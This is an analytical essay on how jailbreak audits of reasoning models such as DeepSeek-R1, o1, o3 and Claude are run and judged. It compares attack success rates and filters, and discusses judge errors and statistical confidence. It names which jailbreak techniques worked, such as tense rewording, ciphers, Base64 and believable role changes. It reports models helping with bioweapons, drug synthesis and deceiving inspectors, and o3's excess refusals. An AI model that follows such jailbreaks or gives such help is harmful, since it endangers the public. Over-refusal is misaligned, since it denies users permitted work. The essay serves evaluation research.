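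For the test in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions in each of 28 categories of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then randomly combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o labeled a response "unsafe" if it broke the safety standards, "safe" if it gave a relevant answer with suitable warnings, and "rejected" if it was a bare refusal by the model or a block by a filter.

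| System | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, plain question | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filters | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filters | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filters | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filters | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
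| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |

The jailbreaks more than tripled the share of unsafe answers from R1 without filters. With the filters on, the same jailbreaks cut it in half. It seems odd that an attack could make a service safer, but the arithmetic is simple. If the filters do nothing except block answers, then:

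unsafe rate of the service = unsafe rate of the model × share of unsafe answers the filters miss

| | Unsafe rate of R1 alone | Share the filters miss | Unsafe rate of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 25.2% | 34% | 8.5% |
| With jailbreaks | 85.9% | 5% | 4.3% |

R1 gave 3.4 times as many unsafe answers to jailbreaks as to plain questions, but the filters missed an almost seven times smaller share of them. Similarly, the filters missed 30% of V3's unsafe answers to plain questions and 6% of its unsafe answers to jailbreaks.

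The keyword step probably explains much of this. V3 reviews an exchange only if the user's message contains a listed word, and a short, plainly worded question may contain none. A jailbreak template adds a lot of text, often about rules, crime or danger, so it is more likely to trigger a review. Under the first of the 11 standards, V3 must also watch for role-play and other manipulation. DeepSeek does not report how often each step caught something, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects. It also gives no results by type of jailbreak. The 4.3% may not apply to ciphers, because an encoded request hides the words that a keyword list would match.

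The filters blocked very few acceptable answers in the jailbreak test. Subtracting the unsafe and rejected shares from 100% leaves 12.2% safe answers from R1 alone and 8.4% from the filtered service. Nearly all of the extra rejections therefore replaced unsafe answers. But DeepSeek did not put harmless questions into the templates, so the test did not measure how often the filters would block harmless requests, such as a novelist's request for a villain's dialogue.

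### Which figures to compare with o1

o1's unsafe rate rose by only 3 percentage points under attack, compared with 61 for R1 without filters. That is a misleading comparison. DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters those companies had in place, so the 12.1% for o1 describes OpenAI's model and its filters together. The matching figure for R1 is 4.3%, which would make R1 the safer of the two.

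DeepSeek concluded that both reasoning models rely more on filters than the other models do. It showed this for R1 by turning the filters off, but it could not do that for o1 and only presumed that strict filters caused o1's many rejections. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety rules and refuse, which could produce the same rejections without a filter. DeepSeek also wrote the questions, collected the templates and designed the filters, so its service had an advantage over o1 in this test.

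Filters can also hide a difference between two models. Without them, jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3 (85.9% against 36.4%). In the filtered service, the rates were only 2 percentage points apart. An auditor who used the chat service could conclude that DeepSeek's reasoning training had barely reduced safety, while one who ran the weights would conclude that it had reduced safety a great deal. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025), an outside evaluation, supports the results for the bare models. It found that DeepSeek's language models handled direct harmful questions well but were brittle under jailbreaks, and that R1 was riskier than V3.

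Results can vary just as widely for plain requests. DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench with and without filters, and with the chain of thought shown or hidden. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, which is 100% minus DeepSeek's safety score.

| DeepSeek-R1 on HarmBench | No filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought shown | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Chain of thought hidden | 42.0% | 3.7% |

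On the same test, the unsafe share was 16.0% for o1, 16.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27.3% for GPT-4o. R1 therefore had the worst or best score of any model in DeepSeek's comparison, depending on the setup. DeepSeek blames the poor scores on copyright requests that R1 did not refuse, such as one for the lyrics of a well-known song. That makes the 65% less alarming, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the four setups, which were all tested on the same requests.

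### Downloaded weights, distilled models and updates

The relevant figure depends on how the attacker gets access to R1. DeepSeek's filters protect only its own service. Someone who downloads R1 to misuse it gets the model without filters, and so do the customers of any company that hosts R1 without adding them. DeepSeek advises companies that deploy R1 to build similar filters.

In 2025, US government testers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the models without filters. NIST reported that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. NIST called R1-0528, the May update, DeepSeek's most secure model, but the update had evidently not solved the problem. The 94% is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek reported for the original R1 without filters, though the requests and jailbreaks differed.

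The gap between 94% and 8% may partly reflect how CAISI accessed the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the companies' interfaces. This cannot be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were also in the comparison, because their weights are not public. CAISI must have accessed those two through a provider, whose filters may have stopped some of the jailbreaks.

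Another problem is that "R1" sometimes refers to a distilled model. Arrieta and Ugarte have DeepSeek-R1 in the title of their paper but tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled version. They compared it with a beta version of o3-mini and noted that OpenAI might not keep the beta's guardrails in the public release. Both models may therefore differ from the ones a reader of the title would expect. The same caution applies to the distilled models that Wu, Li and colleagues tested on HarmBench.

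Newer audits have the same issue. In 2026, Struppek and colleagues wrote that anyone with access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming interface (API) could use the old jailbreak that defeated the model, which suggests that the API had no effective filter against it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open models CAISI had evaluated. But CAISI added that people who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreak prompts.

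### Two tests from February 2025

Two audits appeared within a day of each other in February 2025 and reached quite different conclusions about R1. In *Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI audit, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested the full R1, its 70-billion-parameter distilled version, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used about a dozen jailbreaks, including PAIR, several forms of persuasion, a cipher prompt, and instructions that ban common refusal words. They rated how harmful the responses were with StrongREJECT's scorer.

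Murphy and colleagues wrote that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust to jailbreaks than other models", a much milder result than the 100% attack success rate Cisco had reported three days earlier. The differences between models varied a lot by jailbreak. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, R1 stood out most on non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime. Murphy and colleagues concluded that reasoning alone does not make a model robust. They published the scores for each jailbreak only as a chart, and their StrongREJECT scores aren't comparable with Cisco's rate.

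Murphy and colleagues do not say who hosted the full R1 or whether a filter was active. DeepSeek's later results suggest none was. With filters, R1 gave far fewer unsafe answers under attack than GPT-4o, so a test of the filtered service would probably have made R1 look more robust than the other models.

Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) compared seven AI systems as chatbots. Adversa, a company that sells red-teaming software, tried four jailbreaks on each system, with one forbidden question per jailbreak. Its results table shows that o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all four. All four worked on R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi 1.5 and an experimental "thinking" version of Google's Gemini Flash, and three worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max.

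With four attempts per model, a score of 0% or 100% is weak evidence. A model that failed half the time would resist all four attempts in one test out of 16. Adversa's report also contradicts itself. In the text, the attack based on programming worked on two of the seven systems, but in the table it worked on four. For the attack based on adversarial examples, the count is four in the text and three in the table. The systems were also not equivalent, because the Gemini model was a development version not yet in Google's public app.

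The audit is more useful as evidence about old techniques in chat products. A mixed jailbreak that Adversa had published almost two years earlier still worked on four of the seven systems. Adversa avoided DAN because it thought developers might have trained against that template or blocked it with a filter. It also dropped the best-known optimized suffix because it no longer worked, and wrote that filters usually stop such text before it reaches the model. When a chat product resists a jailbreak, a tester often can't tell whether the model refused the prompt or never received it.

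If Adversa used DeepSeek's own chat service, its four successes out of four look hard to reconcile with an unsafe rate of 4.3%. DeepSeek may have strengthened its filters between February and the date of its own test. The filters review an exchange after R1 has replied and then retract it, so a user may be able to read or save an answer before it disappears. This could also explain the gap, because a tester who saves the text as it appears would count a success, while one who looks at the finished conversation would count a block.

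### OpenAI's tests of Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the filters that would have interfered turned off. Their results are therefore better evidence about the models themselves than most comparisons of closed models. OpenAI (2025), published on August 27, reports OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, with reasoning on in most tests, and compares them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It does not specify which filters the two companies turned off. OpenAI also warned that the comparison was not exact, partly because it knew its own models much better.

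The main jailbreak test was StrongREJECT v2. OpenAI selected 60 questions in areas its policies prohibit and put each into roughly 20 variations, for about 1,200 prompts per model. It reported goodness@0.1, the safety score of the most harmful 10% of responses. All four reasoning models were strongly robust, although each failed on at least a few examples. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. o3 and o4-mini scored somewhat higher than the two Claude models.

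OpenAI then read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of the gap between its own reasoning models and Claude. The grader recognized blunt refusals but often marked more tactful responses as harmful. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. The grader counted Sonnet 4's outright refusal as resistance but marked Opus 4 as failing for setting out lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

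The choice of score magnified the effect of these errors. With about 20 variations of a question, the worst 10% is about two responses, and any safe response that the grader wrongly marks as harmful is likely to be one of them. If the grader made this mistake independently on 5% of responses, 64% of questions would have at least one false failure among their 20 variations. The same error rate would barely change a plain average.

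OpenAI described the results by technique in words and gave no rate for each.

| Technique | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | o3 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request reworded as a question about the past | greatest weakness | more resistant than Claude | fooled much more consistently |
| Encodings and light obfuscation | scattered failures | failed mainly on Base64-style prompts | susceptible |
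| DAN-style role-play | largely resisted | not listed as a weakness | not described |
| Translation into less common languages | some resistance, apparently from not understanding | a few failures | not described |
| Several techniques combined | not described | some failures | not described |

By mid-2025, DAN-style prompts had mostly stopped working on Claude, even with some outside filters relaxed. Encodings still worked occasionally on all of these models. The most effective technique against Claude only changed the tense of the question. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that more reasoning gives little protection when a reworded request looks permissible. o4-mini was also vulnerable, and in one example it gave detailed advice on how restaurants had deceived health inspectors, while the other reasoning models resisted.

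Both Claude models also failed on a few questions without a jailbreak, which OpenAI took as a sign of small gaps in their policies.

### The tutor test, with reasoning on and off

In its other jailbreak test, OpenAI used a system message, which sets the model's instructions before the user writes anything, to tell the model to act as a math tutor and guide students without revealing the answer. OpenAI then tried to persuade the model to reveal it. The test involved no harmful content and measured whether a model keeps to its instructions under pressure, so a model could do poorly on it and still refuse to help with a weapon.

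o3 and o4-mini did very well. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off was also extremely strong, and it outperformed Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. That pair differs in both model and setting, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. But OpenAI's summary also says more generally that in one jailbreak scenario the Claude models did better with reasoning off than on. An auditor who reported only "Claude 4" would hide this difference.

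Every model resisted prompts with far-fetched stories, such as a sudden promotion to superhero tutor. Believable changes of role worked better, especially with some added authority or urgency, and the most effective prompt succeeded against all but one model. Chowdhury and colleagues later found similar results with role-play prompts, where the scenario mattered more than the persona.

o3 and Sonnet 4 failed in different ways. o3 was more likely to accept an appeal to outside authority or to kindness, such as a claim that the student was blind. Sonnet 4 was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had just changed. A test with only one of these types of prompt could have put either model first.

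The position of the instruction also mattered. OpenAI's models accept a developer message as well as a system message, and Claude had no equivalent. When OpenAI added the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to more than 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the main comparison to keep it fair. They would still be useful to a company building a product on GPT-4.1, because it can use the developer message too.

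### Anthropic's findings on o3

Anthropic's companion report, listed under August 2025 on its *Alignment Science Blog*, covered many kinds of worrying behavior and did not focus on jailbreaks. The most relevant part tested whether models would cooperate with simulated users who wanted to cause harm. According to the summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 and the Claude models were much less willing to cooperate than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The latter three gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Sonnet 4 appeared about as cautious as o3. o3 did better than Opus 4 on most of the behaviors Anthropic measured.

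o3 also refused inappropriately more than any other model, in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Some of its resistance to misuse may therefore come from general caution, but a rate of 4% is too small to account for much of it.

The results for o4-mini conflict. OpenAI found it about as robust as o3 against StrongREJECT jailbreaks, while Anthropic found it far more willing to help with misuse. The two labs gave the attacker different powers. OpenAI sent prepared variations of a question. Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold long conversations, in which o4-mini often put up little resistance when the system prompt was permissive. Someone with API access can write such a prompt, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't replace OpenAI's. o4-mini could therefore be fairly safe in a chat app and much less safe as a component in someone else's software.

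Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models also limited what it could test. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. Some of the tests depended on prefill, which lets a tester write the beginning of the model's reply, but outside users of OpenAI's API could not do this. Most of the tests also handled tool use through plain text, against OpenAI's recommendations, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

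### What an audit has to state

An audit of a reasoning model can be repeated only if the auditor states these details:

- **Version:** the exact model identifier, such as R1-0528, and whether it is a distilled model. DeepSeek did this for o1 and GPT-4o by giving the date of each release.
- **Date:** when the test took place. A company can change its filters without renaming the model.
- **Access route:** downloaded weights, the developer's API, another company's hosting, or a chat app.
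- **System prompt:** its full text, or a statement that there was none, and whether the attacker could change it.
- **Reasoning setting:** on or off, any limit on its length, and whether a harmful chain of thought counted as a success.
- **Filters:** which ones were active or relaxed, and how the auditor counted a reply that a filter blocked or retracted.

Outsiders can check the 85.9% for R1 itself much more easily than the 4.3% for DeepSeek's service. Anyone with enough hardware can download the original R1 and test it without filters. For the service, DeepSeek published the full instructions that V3 follows when it reviews an exchange, so outsiders can rebuild that step, but the company only described the keyword list that determines which exchanges V3 reviews.

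## How success is judged and how sure the numbers are

A judge decides which of a model's replies count as successful jailbreaks. The judge may be a word search, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and each makes its own kind of mistake. Chance also affects the measured success rate when an audit has only 37 or 50 cases.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword match, which searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none, even if the reply is evasive or gibberish. A refusal detector, usually a language model asked whether the reply is a refusal, is better at recognizing unusually worded refusals but still doesn't measure whether the answer is useful.

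Trained classifiers learn from labeled replies. Some audits use one built for content moderation, which is a different task from judging whether a jailbreak worked. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can be polite. A general-purpose language model can follow detailed scoring instructions, but its verdicts depend on those instructions and on the reply's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

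Souly and colleagues compared judges' ratings with people's in 2024. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies, and the researchers used the median rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A positive error in the table means the judge rated jailbreaks as more effective than people did.

| Judge | Kind | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | keyword match | +0.48 |
| "Did the model refuse?" | refusal detector | +0.35 |
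| PAIR's judge | language model | +0.15 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | language model | +0.01 |
| HarmBench's classifier | trained classifier | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | trained classifier | −0.16 |

The keyword match also failed to rank the attacks correctly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of 17 jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking.

Human judges are the usual reference, but they also need a definition of success, so "verified by humans" can mean different things. Souly and colleagues asked how useful a reply was to an attacker. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead looked for willingness to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run. The results also depend on which replies people check. In Cisco's audit of R1, human reviewers checked only the replies that the program had marked as successes, which removes false alarms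 but can't recover any successes the program missed.

### Successes with nothing useful in them

One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The original example seemed to show GPT-4 starting to give bomb-making instructions, but the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

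"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more compliant. The first test sent 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any difference in the answers had to come from ability. The second put harmless multiple-choice questions into the same jailbreaks and sent them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers, though a few attacks, including PAIR, still produced useful ones.

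Mu's 2026 comparison includes 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of jailbreak. None of the replies was an explicit refusal, but people judged only 73 of them (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a rate of 100%, even with a perfect refusal detector.

JailbreakBench's judge, a language model that gives a single yes-or-no verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 replies, not far above the 78% that a judge would get by always answering "no". About a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's judge flagged as successful jailbreaks were actually failures. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people 95.2% of the time, ahead of StrongREJECT's rubric at 93.0%.

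Jailbreaks that succeed but produce useless answers may be less common with reasoning models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* compared R1 with V3 on questions that both had answered unsafely, and two scoring models rated R1's answers more helpful. Those ratings may have been higher only because R1's answers were longer and more structured. Stronger evidence comes from FAR.AI's tests, in which jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability.

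### Whether the chain of thought counts

With R1, a judge can read the reasoning as well as the answer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* had GPT-4o judge each separately with the same instructions. On the WildGuard jailbreak prompts, it rated 33.2% of R1's answers safe but only 18.9% of its chains of thought. The paper also reports a 73.9% attack success rate for R1 on this set, which matches neither figure, so the gap between answers and reasoning is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

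The researchers found two main patterns in which an unsafe chain of thought preceded a safer answer. In the more serious one, R1 worked through methods for the harmful task, flagged the problem at the end and refused. In the other, it flagged the risk early and looked for a safer way to respond, but mentioned some related general information in the process. A yes-or-no judge scores both the same, although only the first gives an attacker much help.

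*ReasoningShield* (2025) presents a judge for reading chains of thought. According to its instructions, a little harmful content may be buried in a lot of harmless text, and a refusal at the end doesn't undo what came before it. Judges designed for short answers could easily miss the buried content or treat the whole chain as safe because it ends in a refusal.

An audit of R1 should report two rates: one that counts harmful reasoning the user can see, and one based on answers alone, for comparison with o1 or o3.

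### How judge errors change a success rate

Two error rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use them to calculate what an audit should report on average:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

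In their example, attacks on each of two systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | TPR | FPR | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 60% |

System B looks 14 points easier to attack, although the two are equally vulnerable, and a larger test would not correct this.

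Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a kind of harmless reply from Claude 2.1 that two judges often counted as a successful jailbreak, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. In 2025, OpenAI's grader made a similar error with Claude's more tactful replies. The type of attack also affects accuracy, since a meaningless suffix may produce a garbled reply that the judge misclassifies.

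An auditor who has people label a sample of replies from each model can estimate both error rates and reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System A, this gives (46% − 16%) ÷ (76% − 16%) = 50%. Few audits of reasoning models publish the figures needed for this correction.

False positives matter most for models that rarely fail, because they can then make up most of the reported successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models with plain requests and four kinds of attack, then had people label 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT's trained scorer had flagged as harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's.

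The same classifier had agreed with people on 88.3% of replies in one of Mu's tests. The results are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. A judge can therefore be right about most of a model's replies but wrong about many of those it counts as successes.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is to be credited with a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and a single flag counts as a success, then 50 independent attempts will produce a false success on about 39% of requests. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, would have looked strongest but had the lowest success rate after correction for false positives. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same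 mistakes. Collecting several flagged replies for each request made the results more reliable.

### What the model would have answered anyway

Even with a perfect judge, an auditor can tell whether a jailbreak made any difference only by also asking the same questions plainly and subtracting the rate of harmful answers to those plain requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 200 HarmBench requests, with R1 writing the jailbreaks and Llama Guard judging the answers. The last column below divides the gain by the share of plain requests that did not get a harmful answer.

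| Model | Plain request | With jailbreak | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 72.5 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 62.5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | 48.0 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 42.5 | 61% |

R1 and Gemma look equally unsafe with the jailbreaks, but without them Gemma gave almost no harmful answers, while R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of the requests. R1's gain from the jailbreaks is the smallest of the four, but that doesn't make it the safest model, because it refused fewer requests to begin with. The total rate measures how often an attacker can get a harmful answer, and the gain measures how much of that rate came from the jailbreak.

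Subtracting the success rate of plain requests from that of jailbroken ones isolates the jailbreak's effect only if the model still answers everything it would have answered without the jailbreak, which isn't always the case. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 33.8% of HarmBench requests asked plainly but only 3.1% inside human-written jailbreaks. OpenAI had probably trained the model to refuse such jailbreaks. A safer method is to try each request the same number of times with and without the jailbreak, then count the requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken.

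The direct-request rate must also come from the same audit as the attack success rate. In Holistic AI's audit, R1 gave unsafe answers to at most two of 100 plain harmful requests, while Marjanović and colleagues found a rate of 30%. The two tests used different requests and judges, so subtracting one audit's direct-request rate from the other's attack success rate would be meaningless.

A high success rate on direct requests can also mean that the requests aren't harmful. In the set of 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, models had answered between 80% and 94% of direct requests in some categories. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Souly and colleagues found a similar problem in another set, which included a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 readily answered.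 Someone has to read the requests to tell whether a high rate comes from weak safeguards or badly chosen questions.

### How much could be luck

An audit tests a sample of possible attacks, so its success rate would vary somewhat with a different sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The limits for 0 of 37 and 50 of 50 are exact, and the others use Wilson's method, a standard approximation.

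| Audit and model | Successful attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI, o1 | 0 of 37 | 0–9.5% |
| Holistic AI, R1 | 25 of 37 | 51–80% |
| Cisco, R1 | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
| Cisco, o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 16–40% |
| Companion paper, o1-preview | 28 of 50 | 42–69% |

The limit for o1 comes from asking how often a worse model could get the same perfect score. A model that failed on 9.5% of such prompts would resist all 37 about 2.5% of the time:

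(1 − 0.095)^37 ≈ 0.025

Holistic AI's perfect score for o1 therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in eleven. Cisco's 100% attack success rate for R1 is also compatible with a true rate of 93%.

The two intervals for o1-preview don't overlap, and neither do the two for R1, so chance alone does not easily explain either gap. The o1-preview comparison assumes that the companion paper also tested 50 requests.

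Confidence intervals account for random sampling error, but not for judge errors. They also depend on the sample representing some larger set. Cisco drew its requests at random from HarmBench, so its intervals apply to HarmBench's text requests. Holistic AI's prompts were not a random sample of all jailbreaks, so its intervals are harder to interpret.

Comparing two strong models takes far more data than most audits have. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

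### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur's July 2026 paper also covers how much an auditor learns when every attack fails. The auditor learns less if the model failures they are worried about are rare, because a risky model would then probably pass anyway, whereas it would be very unlikely to pass if those failures were common. The table uses Kaur's formula, (1 − failure rate)^*n*, to calculate the chance of passing a test with *n* prompts.

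| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result, 37 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 95% |

Finding no failures on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Holistic AI's 37 prompts could rule out a failure rate as high as R1's, but a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 37 more than two times out of three.

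Kaur measures the evidence by comparing how likely a test result is from a risky model and from one that fails half as often. If the risky model fails on 1% of prompts, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure. Even a single failure favors the safer model, because the risky one would fail about five times on average. If the risky model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to have no failures. A single failure is then slightly stronger evidence, favoring the risky model by about 1.5 to 1.

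These calculations require assumptions about the usually unknown harm rate, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. They still correct a common overreaction to the weaknesses of benchmarks. A modest test can reveal a lot about frequent failures, but even 100,000 prompts may be too few to assess the rarest and most serious ones.

The attack also has to be able to expose a weak model. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable. Cisco's and Holistic AI's audits come close to this because their attacks often succeeded against R1, so the lower rates for OpenAI's models can't be due to attacks that never work. An attack that breaks nearly every model, including acceptably safe ones, is also a poor test, because its occasional failure reveals little about the model that resisted it.

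### When many trials share one template

Kaur's calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent. In jailbreak audits they often aren't, because the audits reuse a template with many requests or send variations of it. If a developer has trained a model against DAN, for example, all the DAN prompts in a test are likely to fail together. Older, well-known jailbreaks are especially prone to this problem.

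Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in each related group, and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, a test's effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

Suppose Holistic AI's 37 prompts came in groups of four related templates with a *ρ* of 0.5. The group size and *ρ* are invented, since the company has not published the full set of prompts. With these values, the effective sample would be about 15 prompts, and the upper limit on o1's failure rate would rise from 9.5% to roughly 22%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into an ordinary confidence formula gives only a rough guide, but a result with no failures is clearly weaker evidence when the prompts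 are related.

Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. A tester who sends 100 messages in one search and fails has one failed trial, and would have to start again from scratch to get a second.

Repeated sampling can also make it unclear whether an audit is counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that fail, even though a response is what a user receives.

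Whether a shared template is a problem depends on the claim. FAR.AI's 100% success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Pro is good evidence about the one old jailbreak tested, because the requests varied and the claim concerns only that template. If the same test had produced no successes, it would have shown that the model resists that template, but almost nothing about whether it resists role-play in general. With *ρ* at 0.5, 100 requests in a single template provide about as much information as two independent trials.
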